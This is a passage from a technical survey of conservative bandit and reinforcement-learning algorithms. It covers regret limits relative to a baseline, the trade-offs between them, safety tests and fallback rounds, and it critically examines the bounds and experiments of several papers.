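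The limit applies to the baseline regret, which is the baseline's total reward minus the learner's. Playing the baseline leaves it unchanged, so fallback rounds no longer make room for more exploration. If every alternative's reward is 0.1 lower than the baseline's, a limit of 50 allows 500 exploratory rounds, however long the run is, and the learner must play the baseline in all other rounds. *SHPRR* (2026) imposes such a limit at every play in a related problem, where the goal is to identify the best action.

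With full information, where the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round, it can keep its loss against the baseline within a fixed limit with only a modest increase in its regret against the other actions. According to Lattimore's summary of work by Hutter and Poland from 2005, a learner can give each action a prior weight ρ_i and keep its regret against that action to order √(T log(1/ρ_i)). For example, over T = 10,000 rounds, a learner could give the baseline a prior weight of 1 − 1/T and divide the rest equally among four alternatives. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is then about 1 against the baseline and 325 against each alternative, compared with 127 against each action if all five had equal weights.

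Even-Dar and colleagues (2008) obtained constant regret to a baseline that may be a random mixture of actions, and Koolen (2013) worked out the exact trade-off for two actions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* cites a theorem by Even-Dar and colleagues that rules out combining regret of order √T to the best action with logarithmic regret to an equal mixture of two actions. A learner with this protection therefore has to accept slightly more than √T regret to the best action, for example an extra logarithmic factor.

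### Lattimore's frontier for bandit feedback

With bandit feedback, the learner risks a loss against the baseline each time it tries an alternative. Lattimore determines how much this costs when rewards are random with unknown means. Let B_i be the largest expected regret an algorithm can have against action i on any problem. Apart from constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a given list of values B_i, each at most T, if and only if

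B_i ≥ min{T, Σ T/B_j} for every action i,

where the sum runs over all the other actions j. The lists that only just satisfy these conditions form the Pareto frontier: reducing one value means increasing another.

With a baseline and four alternatives, the balanced choice for 10,000 rounds is 200 for every action, because 4 · 10,000/200 = 200. If the baseline's value is B_0 and the four alternatives each have value B, the condition for the baseline becomes B ≥ 4T/B_0. The table omits constants.

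| Limit on baseline regret | Regret against each alternative, T = 10,000 | Regret against each alternative, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a limit of 4, the regret against the alternatives can be as large as the number of rounds, so there is no useful guarantee. Any other fixed limit also leads to linear regret, but with a smaller slope, such as 0.08 per round at a limit of 50. In the running example, a learner that always played the baseline would lose 0.1 per round, which is hardly worse.

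The proof uses the same kind of comparison as the 2016 lower bound. To keep its regret against alternative j within B_j, the learner must be able to detect an advantage of about 4B_j/T, which takes at least T²/(32B_j²) plays of j. If j is instead worse by the same amount, the learner loses at least T/(8B_j) against the baseline on those plays. Summing these losses over all alternatives gives the condition on B_0.

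The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. Lattimore's lower bound has a factor of 8 on each value, and Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm that achieves the frontier, may exceed each value by a factor of 252. With the factor of 8 included, limiting the loss against the baseline to 50 over a million rounds forces a regret of only about 1,130 against some alternative, compared with 80,000 in the table. The lower bound still holds for adversarial rewards, and the weighted version of Exp3 comes within a logarithmic factor of (K + 1)T/B_0. Lattimore leaves open which of these two bounds is tight.

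Simulations with 5,000 rounds and ten actions showed the same trade-off. Unbalanced MOSS had lower regret than the balanced version when the best action was one of the two it favoured most, and higher regret when the best action was any of the other eight.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* gives an explicit lower bound for two actions, one of which is the baseline with a fixed loss. If a learner's regret against the baseline over T rounds is at most B, where B is at least 1 and below √T/30, then on some problem with random losses its regret against the best action is at least T/(330B). For B = 10 and a billion rounds, this bound is about 303,000, almost ten times √T.

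### A baseline that explores

Lattimore's result applies to a baseline that always plays the same action. Müller and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the baseline randomizes and plays every action with probability at least κ, as the uniform strategy in rock-paper-scissors does with κ = 1/3. For adversarial rewards, they obtain expected regret of at most 1 against the baseline and regret of order √T/κ against the best action, up to logarithmic factors.

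Their algorithm adapts Phased Aggression, a full-information method by Even-Dar and colleagues, to bandit feedback. In each phase k, the learner follows an Exp3-type algorithm with probability w and the baseline mixture with probability 1 − w.

1. It starts with w = 1/R, where R is an upper limit on the regret of the Exp3-type algorithm over the whole run.
2. After each round, it estimates the losses of all actions. For the action it played, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability of playing that action. For the others it is 0. These estimates are correct on average.
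3. When the baseline's estimated loss in the current phase exceeds that of the best single action by more than 2R, the learner doubles w and restarts the Exp3-type algorithm.
4. Once w reaches 1, it runs Exp3 alone until the end.

Doubling w in each phase keeps the baseline regret below a constant. In phase k, w is 2^(k−1)/R. The Exp3-type algorithm loses at most R against the baseline, and this loss is weighted by w, so the phase adds at most 2^(k−1) to the estimated baseline regret. If the phase ends because of the test in step 3, the baseline is more than 2R behind the best action and the Exp3-type algorithm is at most R behind it. The algorithm is then more than R ahead of the baseline, so with weight w the learner has gained at least 2^(k−1). For example, after three completed phases the learner is ahead by at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and it can lose at most 8 in the fourth. The same calculation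 applies to every phase, so the total loss never exceeds 1.

The limit R is finite because the baseline explores, which keeps the loss estimates bounded. Each estimate involves dividing by the probability of playing an action, which is at least κ/2 while w is at most 1/2, so no estimate exceeds 2/κ. The paper sets R to √(2T log M)/κ, where M is the number of actions, but the two terms in the proof's regret bound add up to twice that amount. Doubling R repairs the proof and changes only the constants.

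The phases can be very long. Suppose the baseline in the running example plays its usual action with probability 0.6 and each alternative with probability 0.1. Its mean reward is 0.48, which is 0.12 below the best action's. For a run of a billion rounds, the corrected R is about 1.13 million, so each phase lasts about 19 million rounds. The learner needs 21 phases, or about 400 million rounds, before w reaches 1.

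Müller and colleagues also prove that if regret to the baseline is constant, regret to the best action must be at least of order √(T/κ). This rate reflects the baseline's own exploration. In T rounds, the baseline tries each action at least κT times, and the learner can make the same trials without adding to its baseline regret. These trials are enough to detect a difference in means of about 1/√(κT), and missing a smaller difference for the whole run adds at most about T/√(κT) = √(T/κ) to the regret to the best action. If the baseline never explores, every trial of an alternative may add to the baseline regret, so a fixed limit on that regret allows only a fixed amount of exploration. Müller and colleagues match the lower bound with a separate algorithm for random rewards, but for adversarial rewards the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(1/κ).

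A company can't avoid Lattimore's frontier just by calling a mixture its baseline. The mixture above earns 0.02 less per round than the original page, a loss of 200 over 10,000 rounds. The limit of 1 applies to the loss against the mixture, so the method helps only if the existing policy already randomises or the company accepts the loss from randomising.

Müller and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm for multi-step games on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in five runs of 1,000 rounds each. The safe strategy doesn't use every action, so they limited the learner to the actions it does use, which gives κ = 1/3. Their algorithm never lost money to the safe strategy or to an ordinary learning algorithm. Against two fixed, flawed opponents, it first won about as much as the safe strategy and then began to exploit their mistakes. The ordinary algorithm also came to exploit them, but only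 after losing money.

### Routes and other combinations

When actions are combinations of components, such as routes made up of roads, there may be far too many to require the baseline to play every one. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, a preprint from October 2026, studies semi-bandit feedback, where the learner sees the loss of each component it selects, such as the delay on each road. The baseline then only has to include each component with probability at least κ. With three components, a baseline that plays {1, 2} or {2, 3} with equal probability meets this condition with κ = 1/2. It never plays {1, 3}, but the learner can estimate that pair's loss from the losses of its components.

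The preprint's algorithm, DUET, doubles the learner's weight in much the same way but doesn't need to know T. It starts with a small value of R and doubles it whenever the learning algorithm's estimated regret exceeds it, then starts again with a low weight. Each value of R can add at most 2m to the expected baseline regret, where m is the largest number of components in an action and each component's loss is at most 1. The number of values grows only logarithmically, and the total is at most

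2m · (3 + ⌈log₂(2T/κ)⌉).

In the example with three components, this limit is 76 after 10,000 rounds, 100 after a million and 140 after a billion.

DUET also has regret of order √(T/κ) to the best action under adversarial losses, up to logarithmic factors. If the losses are random and the best action beats every other by at least Δ, the regret is of order (log T)⁴/(κΔ). Both bounds hold without telling DUET which case applies. The logarithms make the adversarial bound weak at realistic horizons, because the bound contains the cube of the bracket above. In the three-component example with a billion rounds, the bound is about 5.6 billion even if its unspecified constant is 1, which is more than any learner could lose. The baseline guarantee has much smaller constants, but it holds only in expectation, so a single run can fall further behind the baseline than the guarantee allows.

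## Contexts, comparisons and sequential decisions

CLUCB verifies that an action is safe by checking every parameter in an ellipsoid, which requires linear rewards and a numerical reward for each play. There is no such ellipsoid when a neural network predicts the rewards, and the learner never sees a numerical reward when users only choose between two options. In a task with many steps, falling back means following the baseline policy for a whole episode. Each case needs a different safety test, although most of these tests still limit the number of fallback rounds.

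### General cost functions and neural networks

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, let an action's mean be any function from a known class. They work with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the floor becomes a ceiling:

total mean cost after t rounds ≤ (1 + α) · (total mean cost of the baseline).

This can be much stricter than the reward version. A baseline that fails 1% of the time has a mean cost of 0.01, so with α = 0.1 the learner may add only 0.001 per round. If success had a reward of 1 and failure 0, the reward version would allow a loss of 0.099 per round.

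UCB needs a confidence bound for each action, which is hard to obtain for a general function. A version exists for neural networks, but its regret bound can grow linearly with T in the worst case. Deb and colleagues therefore use a regression oracle, any method that predicts costs and learns from each observation. They assume only that the oracle's total squared error after m predictions exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most Reg(m). This limits the total error over many rounds but not the error for any single action.

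Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, chooses its proposal at random by inverse gap weighting. If ŷ_a is the predicted cost of action a and ŷ_z is the lowest prediction among K actions, every action other than z has probability

1 / (K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_z)),

and z has the remaining probability. With K = 4 and γ = 100, an action whose predicted cost is 0.2 above the lowest has a probability of about 4%. The learner raises γ as it explores, so it tries apparently poor actions less often.

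The safety test adds up

- the predicted cost of the proposal;
- the predicted costs of the m past exploratory rounds, averaged over the learner's random choice in each round;
- the known baseline costs of past fallback rounds;
- a margin of 16√(m(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))) for prediction error.

The learner plays the proposal if the sum is at most 1 + α times the baseline's total cost, including the current round.

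The printed test has no margin before the first exploratory round, because m is 0 until then. If the baseline's cost and the predicted cost are both 0.5, the test passes in round 1 even if the action's true cost is 1. Counting the proposal in m would fix this. With δ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the margin would be at least 49, and the learner would need about 975 baseline rounds before it first explored.

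The number of fallback rounds is at most of order

K(Reg(T) + log(1/δ)) / (αy_l(Δ_l + αy_l)),

where y_l is the baseline's lowest cost and Δ_l the smallest baseline gap. The proof again looks at the last fallback round. Deb and colleagues note that a test based on observed costs would also keep the learner below the ceiling, but they could not bound the count for it.

For suitably wide neural networks, Reg(T) is of order log T, so the fallback regret is a separate term but grows slowly with the length of the run. The abstract gives this term as K/α, which is correct only if the baseline gap has a positive lower bound Δ_l. If Δ_l can be 0, the term is of order K/α².

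A second algorithm, C-FastCB, trains its oracle with a logarithmic loss. Its ordinary regret depends on the total cost of the best actions instead of T, which helps when good actions have costs near zero. With neural networks, its fallback term also grows with log T.

Deb and colleagues tested their two algorithms on six classification datasets turned into bandit problems. Choosing the correct class gave a loss of 0.01, choosing any other class gave a loss of 1, and the baseline always chose the same class. Both algorithms had lower regret over 5,000 rounds than a linear conservative learner, averaged over ten runs. The researchers also report that both algorithms satisfied the performance constraint in a separate comparison on four datasets, with 100 runs and α from 0.02 to 0.1.

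These baselines were weak. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same one gives an average loss of about 0.90 per round, no better than guessing. At α = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.99, close to the loss of 1 from being wrong every time. Even so, with the printed margin and δ = 0.001, a learner that always found the correct class could explore in only about 140 of the 5,000 rounds. The reported regret grew more slowly than so little exploration would allow, so the experiments probably used a smaller margin.

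### Contexts known only as a forecast

Lin and colleagues adapt CLUCB for a farm adviser who has only a weather forecast. The learner replaces each action's feature vector with its average over the forecast distribution, then uses these averages both to propose an action and to test it.

The safety guarantee has a gap because the constraint applies to the mean reward under the actual weather, while the test uses only the average over the forecast. A crop with an expected yield of 0.6 might yield 0.9 in a wet season and 0.3 in a dry one, so several dry seasons could put the learner below the floor. Over m exploratory rounds, the totals under the actual weather and the forecast typically differ by order √m. An extra deduction of that order would cover the difference, and the number of fallback rounds would still be bounded independently of T. The printed test also uses the baseline's reward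 under the actual weather, which an adviser can't know at planting time.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on maize, using 2,158 yield measurements for 24 varieties at 22 locations. Each context had 28 numbers, six for weather and soil and 22 to identify the field. They fitted a model to these data and used its predictions, with added noise, as rewards. The baseline was the 16th-best variety, and they averaged the results over 100 trials.

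As expected, the unconstrained learner that knew the conditions had the lowest regret, followed by CLUCB with the same information and then by the learner with only a forecast. After 1,000 rounds, the difference in regret between the first and last of these was smaller for larger values of α. Since a fitted model generated the rewards, the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform when the model predicts yields badly.

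### Comparisons instead of rewards

In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, a user compares two items in each round, which is also the kind of feedback that developers collect to fine-tune language models. Each item has an unknown utility f, and the user prefers x to y with probability

σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A utility difference of 0.5 gives the better item a 62% chance of winning the comparison. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, so the learner can infer only differences in utility from comparisons.

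For this reason, the preprint applies the constraint to scores rather than utilities. An item's score is the probability that it would beat the best item available in that round, so the best item scores 1/2. After every round, the scores of the better item in each pair displayed so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total score. If the baseline's utility is 0.5 below the best item's, its score is about 0.378. With α = 0.1, the better item in a pair that just meets the requirement has a utility about 0.66 below the best item's.

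The constraint counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. The learner can choose the other item for the information it provides, whereas comparing the baseline with itself would provide none. But the constraint allows a user to see one very poor item in every round. Regret, by contrast, uses the average utility of both items.

### How CLUCB's test can fail forever

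The preprint constructs a problem in which a learner using CLUCB's test never stops falling back on the baseline, even though the learner is told the baseline's exact utility in each round. In this problem, α = 0.1 and each round offers two new items with features (1, u), where u is random between 0 and 1. The true parameter is (0.5, 0.225), so an item's utility is 0.5 + 0.225u. The baseline is always the worse of the two items, so no pair the learner could show would violate the constraint.

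The learner can't prove this with CLUCB's test.

1. A comparison depends on the difference between two feature vectors, here (0, u − u′). The first coordinate is always 0, so the data never reveal the first parameter.
2. The parameter (0, 0.225) predicts exactly the same comparisons as the true one. It stays in the confidence set in every round, as long as the true parameter does.
3. Under that parameter, no item has a utility above 0.225. CLUCB's test uses the worst parameter in the set, so it credits an exploratory round with at most 0.225.
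4. The floor rises by at least 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 per round. Each exploratory round therefore takes at least 0.225 from the provable budget.
5. A fallback round adds a tenth of the baseline's utility, which is at most 0.0725.

The learner thus needs more than three fallback rounds for every exploratory round, however long it runs, so at least three-quarters of all rounds are fallback rounds. (The preprint's looser estimates give 45%.) Each fallback round shows the worse item, so the regret grows linearly.

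The preprint proves that regret is very likely to be at least 0.0014 per round in a long enough run. This bound is low because the proof allows for a learner that falls back mostly when the two items are almost equally good. If fallback rounds were unrelated to the difference in quality between the items, they would add at least 0.028 per round.

Pairing the baseline with a more informative alternative would not help, because the learner cannot learn the first parameter from any comparison. The problem comes from the safety test. If the learner knows the baseline's utilities, a simple fix is to measure every displayed pair relative to the baseline, which removes the first coordinate and the uncertainty about it. Reserve-C4B's joint bounds also rely on shared uncertainty cancelling.

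### A test based on utility gaps

The preprint's algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, doesn't need absolute utilities at all. In each round it takes these steps.

1. It discards every item that is provably worse than another.
2. From the remaining items, it proposes the pair whose utility difference is most uncertain.
3. It calculates c, an upper limit on how far any remaining item can be below the best one.
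4. It credits the pair with a score of 1/2 − c/4, subtracts 1 − α times the baseline's score, and adds the result to its budget. If the budget stays non-negative, it shows the pair.
5. Otherwise, it shows the baseline with the remaining item whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain. This adds α times the baseline's score to the budget.

The credit in step 4 starts at 1/2 because the best item always scores 1/2, whatever its utility. In the problem above, the learner can therefore prove that a pair is good once it knows the second parameter well enough.

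A rejected pair is one whose utility difference may still be very uncertain. By the triangle inequality, the pair shown instead is at least half as uncertain. Fallback rounds therefore reduce the same uncertainty that caused the rejection, and the sum of all the limits c, including those from rejected proposals, grows only like √t apart from a logarithm. If s is the baseline's lowest possible score, a fallback in round t requires

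4αs·t < (sum of the limits c up to round t).

The left side grows faster, so there is a last fallback round that doesn't depend on T. The regret bound is of order

d√T/κ + Δ_h·d²/(κ²α²s²),

ignoring logarithms, where Δ_h is the largest baseline gap and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible utility differences. The cost of falling back is again a separate, constant term.

The constant doesn't require informative fallback rounds. If the learner showed the baseline twice in each fallback round, it would learn only from exploratory rounds, as CLUCB does. Over m exploratory rounds, the total of the limits c would still grow only like √m, while the rest of the credit would add at least α/2 per round to the budget. Pairing the baseline with an informative option lets the learner reduce its uncertainty while it builds up the budget, but the theorem doesn't show how many rounds this saves.

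The constant can be very large. With d = 4, α = 0.1, δ = 0.001, a maximum baseline gap of 0.5 and the other parameters equal to 1, the limit is about 340 million rounds. With these values, utility differences are at most 2, so κ is about 0.105. If they could reach 5, κ would be about 0.0066 and the factor 1/κ² would be about 250 times as large.

The learner doesn't need to know the baseline's exact score. It can use 1/2 as the upper limit when it tests a proposal and s when it credits a fallback round. The preprint proves the same guarantees for this version.

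### General utilities and the dueling experiments

For nonlinear utilities, the preprint combines inverse gap weighting with an oracle that predicts comparisons. This algorithm, BTIGW-BC, calculates one limit on its total regret so far instead of a limit c for each pair, and explores only if the accumulated credits cover a quarter of that limit. In fallback rounds it still draws the baseline's partner by inverse gap weighting and updates the oracle.

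If the oracle's regret grows more slowly than T, the learner stops falling back after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on T. The algorithm restarts the oracle in blocks of doubling length, so its settings depend on the current round, not the horizon. A similar change should remove the log T from the fallback bound for neural networks. That log T appears because the bound uses Reg(T), when the oracle's regret up to the last fallback round would be enough.

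The experiments ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems per setting. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, and must be at least 1 − α.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Items per round | 50 | 40 |
| α | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lowest average safety ratio, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the floor, unconstrained | about 100 | about 190 |
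| Lowest average safety ratio, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of the conservative learner relative to the unconstrained one | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always choosing the baseline relative to the conservative learner | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

When the constraint was loose or there were only ten items, BTIGW-BC had about the same regret as the unconstrained learner or less. The conservative algorithms' average ratio over all 50 problems stayed above the floor in every setting, but individual runs could have fallen below it.

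The learners also used much narrower confidence bounds than the theory requires. For linear utilities, the conservative learner multiplied its confidence radius by 0.05, a value chosen on separate trial runs. The theorem doesn't cover bounds this narrow, so the experiments are evidence that the method is safe in practice, but not that the guarantee holds.

### Lists of recommendations

A search engine shows a list of results, and the user reads from the top until something makes them stop. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that chooses such lists and sees feedback only for the items the user reached. The learner must keep the total reward of its lists above a fixed share of what a baseline list would earn.

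Their safety test values every item in the past lists and the proposed list at its lower confidence bound. This is safe under their assumption that a list's reward never falls when one of its items improves. But the test takes the worst value of each item separately, so it can be more pessimistic than CLUCB's. Learning can also be slower, because users may rarely reach the lower positions.

Wang and colleagues state that the constraint adds a constant amount of regret, whether or not the learner knows the baseline's reward. However, their printed algorithm sets δ = 1/√n for a run of n rounds, and such a bound is constant only if δ stays fixed as n grows.

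### Decisions over whole episodes

In a Markov decision process, each action affects both the immediate reward and the learner's next state. A robot that takes a wrong turn, for example, has to continue from where it ends up. Yang and colleagues consider episodes of H steps. Before each episode, the learner chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state and step, and follows it to the end. The policy's value is its expected total reward over the episode.

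The constraint and the test have the same form as before, with policy values in place of action means. The learner needs a lower confidence bound on the value of a policy, which it can get by estimating the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A fallback round is now an entire episode under the baseline policy.

A tabular process has S states and A actions, and the learner makes separate estimates for each state-action pair. A low-rank process can have infinitely many states, but its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In the table, T is the number of episodes, μ0 is the baseline's value and Δ0 is the best policy's value minus μ0. The fallback regret is the last column multiplied by Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)). All entries omit constants and logarithms.

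| Setting | Bound | Ordinary regret | Factor in the fallback regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Lower | √(H³SAT) | SAH³ |
| Tabular | Upper, CUCBVI (2020) | √(H³SAT) | S²AH⁵ |
| Tabular | Upper, Yang and colleagues | √(H³SAT) | SAH³ |
| Low-rank | Lower | √(d²H³T) | d²H³ |
| Low-rank | Upper, Yang and colleagues | √(d³H⁴T) | d³H⁴ |

Garcelon and colleagues proposed the CUCBVI algorithm in a second 2020 paper, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Its fallback term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of SH², or 1,000 for ten states (S) and ten steps (H). Yang and colleagues remove this factor with their general reduction, so the tabular upper and lower bounds match apart from constants and logarithms.

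If the rewards per step stay the same, the number of fallback episodes grows in proportion to H rather than H³, because μ0 and Δ0 also grow in proportion to H. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 per step and a gap of 0.1 per step, the formula gives about 53,000 fallback episodes, or 530,000 steps.

For low-rank processes, the 2022 upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of dH in the fallback term and √(dH) in the ordinary term, because of the unconstrained algorithm used as a subroutine. Yang and colleagues cite another algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order √(d²H⁴T). If the learner knows Δ0, running that algorithm after an opening block of baseline episodes would reduce the gap in the fallback term to a factor of H. An unconstrained algorithm with regret of order √(d²H³T) would remove the gap in the fallback term. The lower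 bound is also less secure here, because its only support in the appendix is an extrapolation from linear bandits and tabular processes.

The formal setting in the appendix assumes that a fallback episode returns the baseline's value and ends at once, so the learner sees no states or transitions. In practice, the baseline would usually run in the same environment, and each fallback episode would give the learner data on the states it visits. These lower bounds don't settle whether a learner that uses such data could need fewer fallback episodes.
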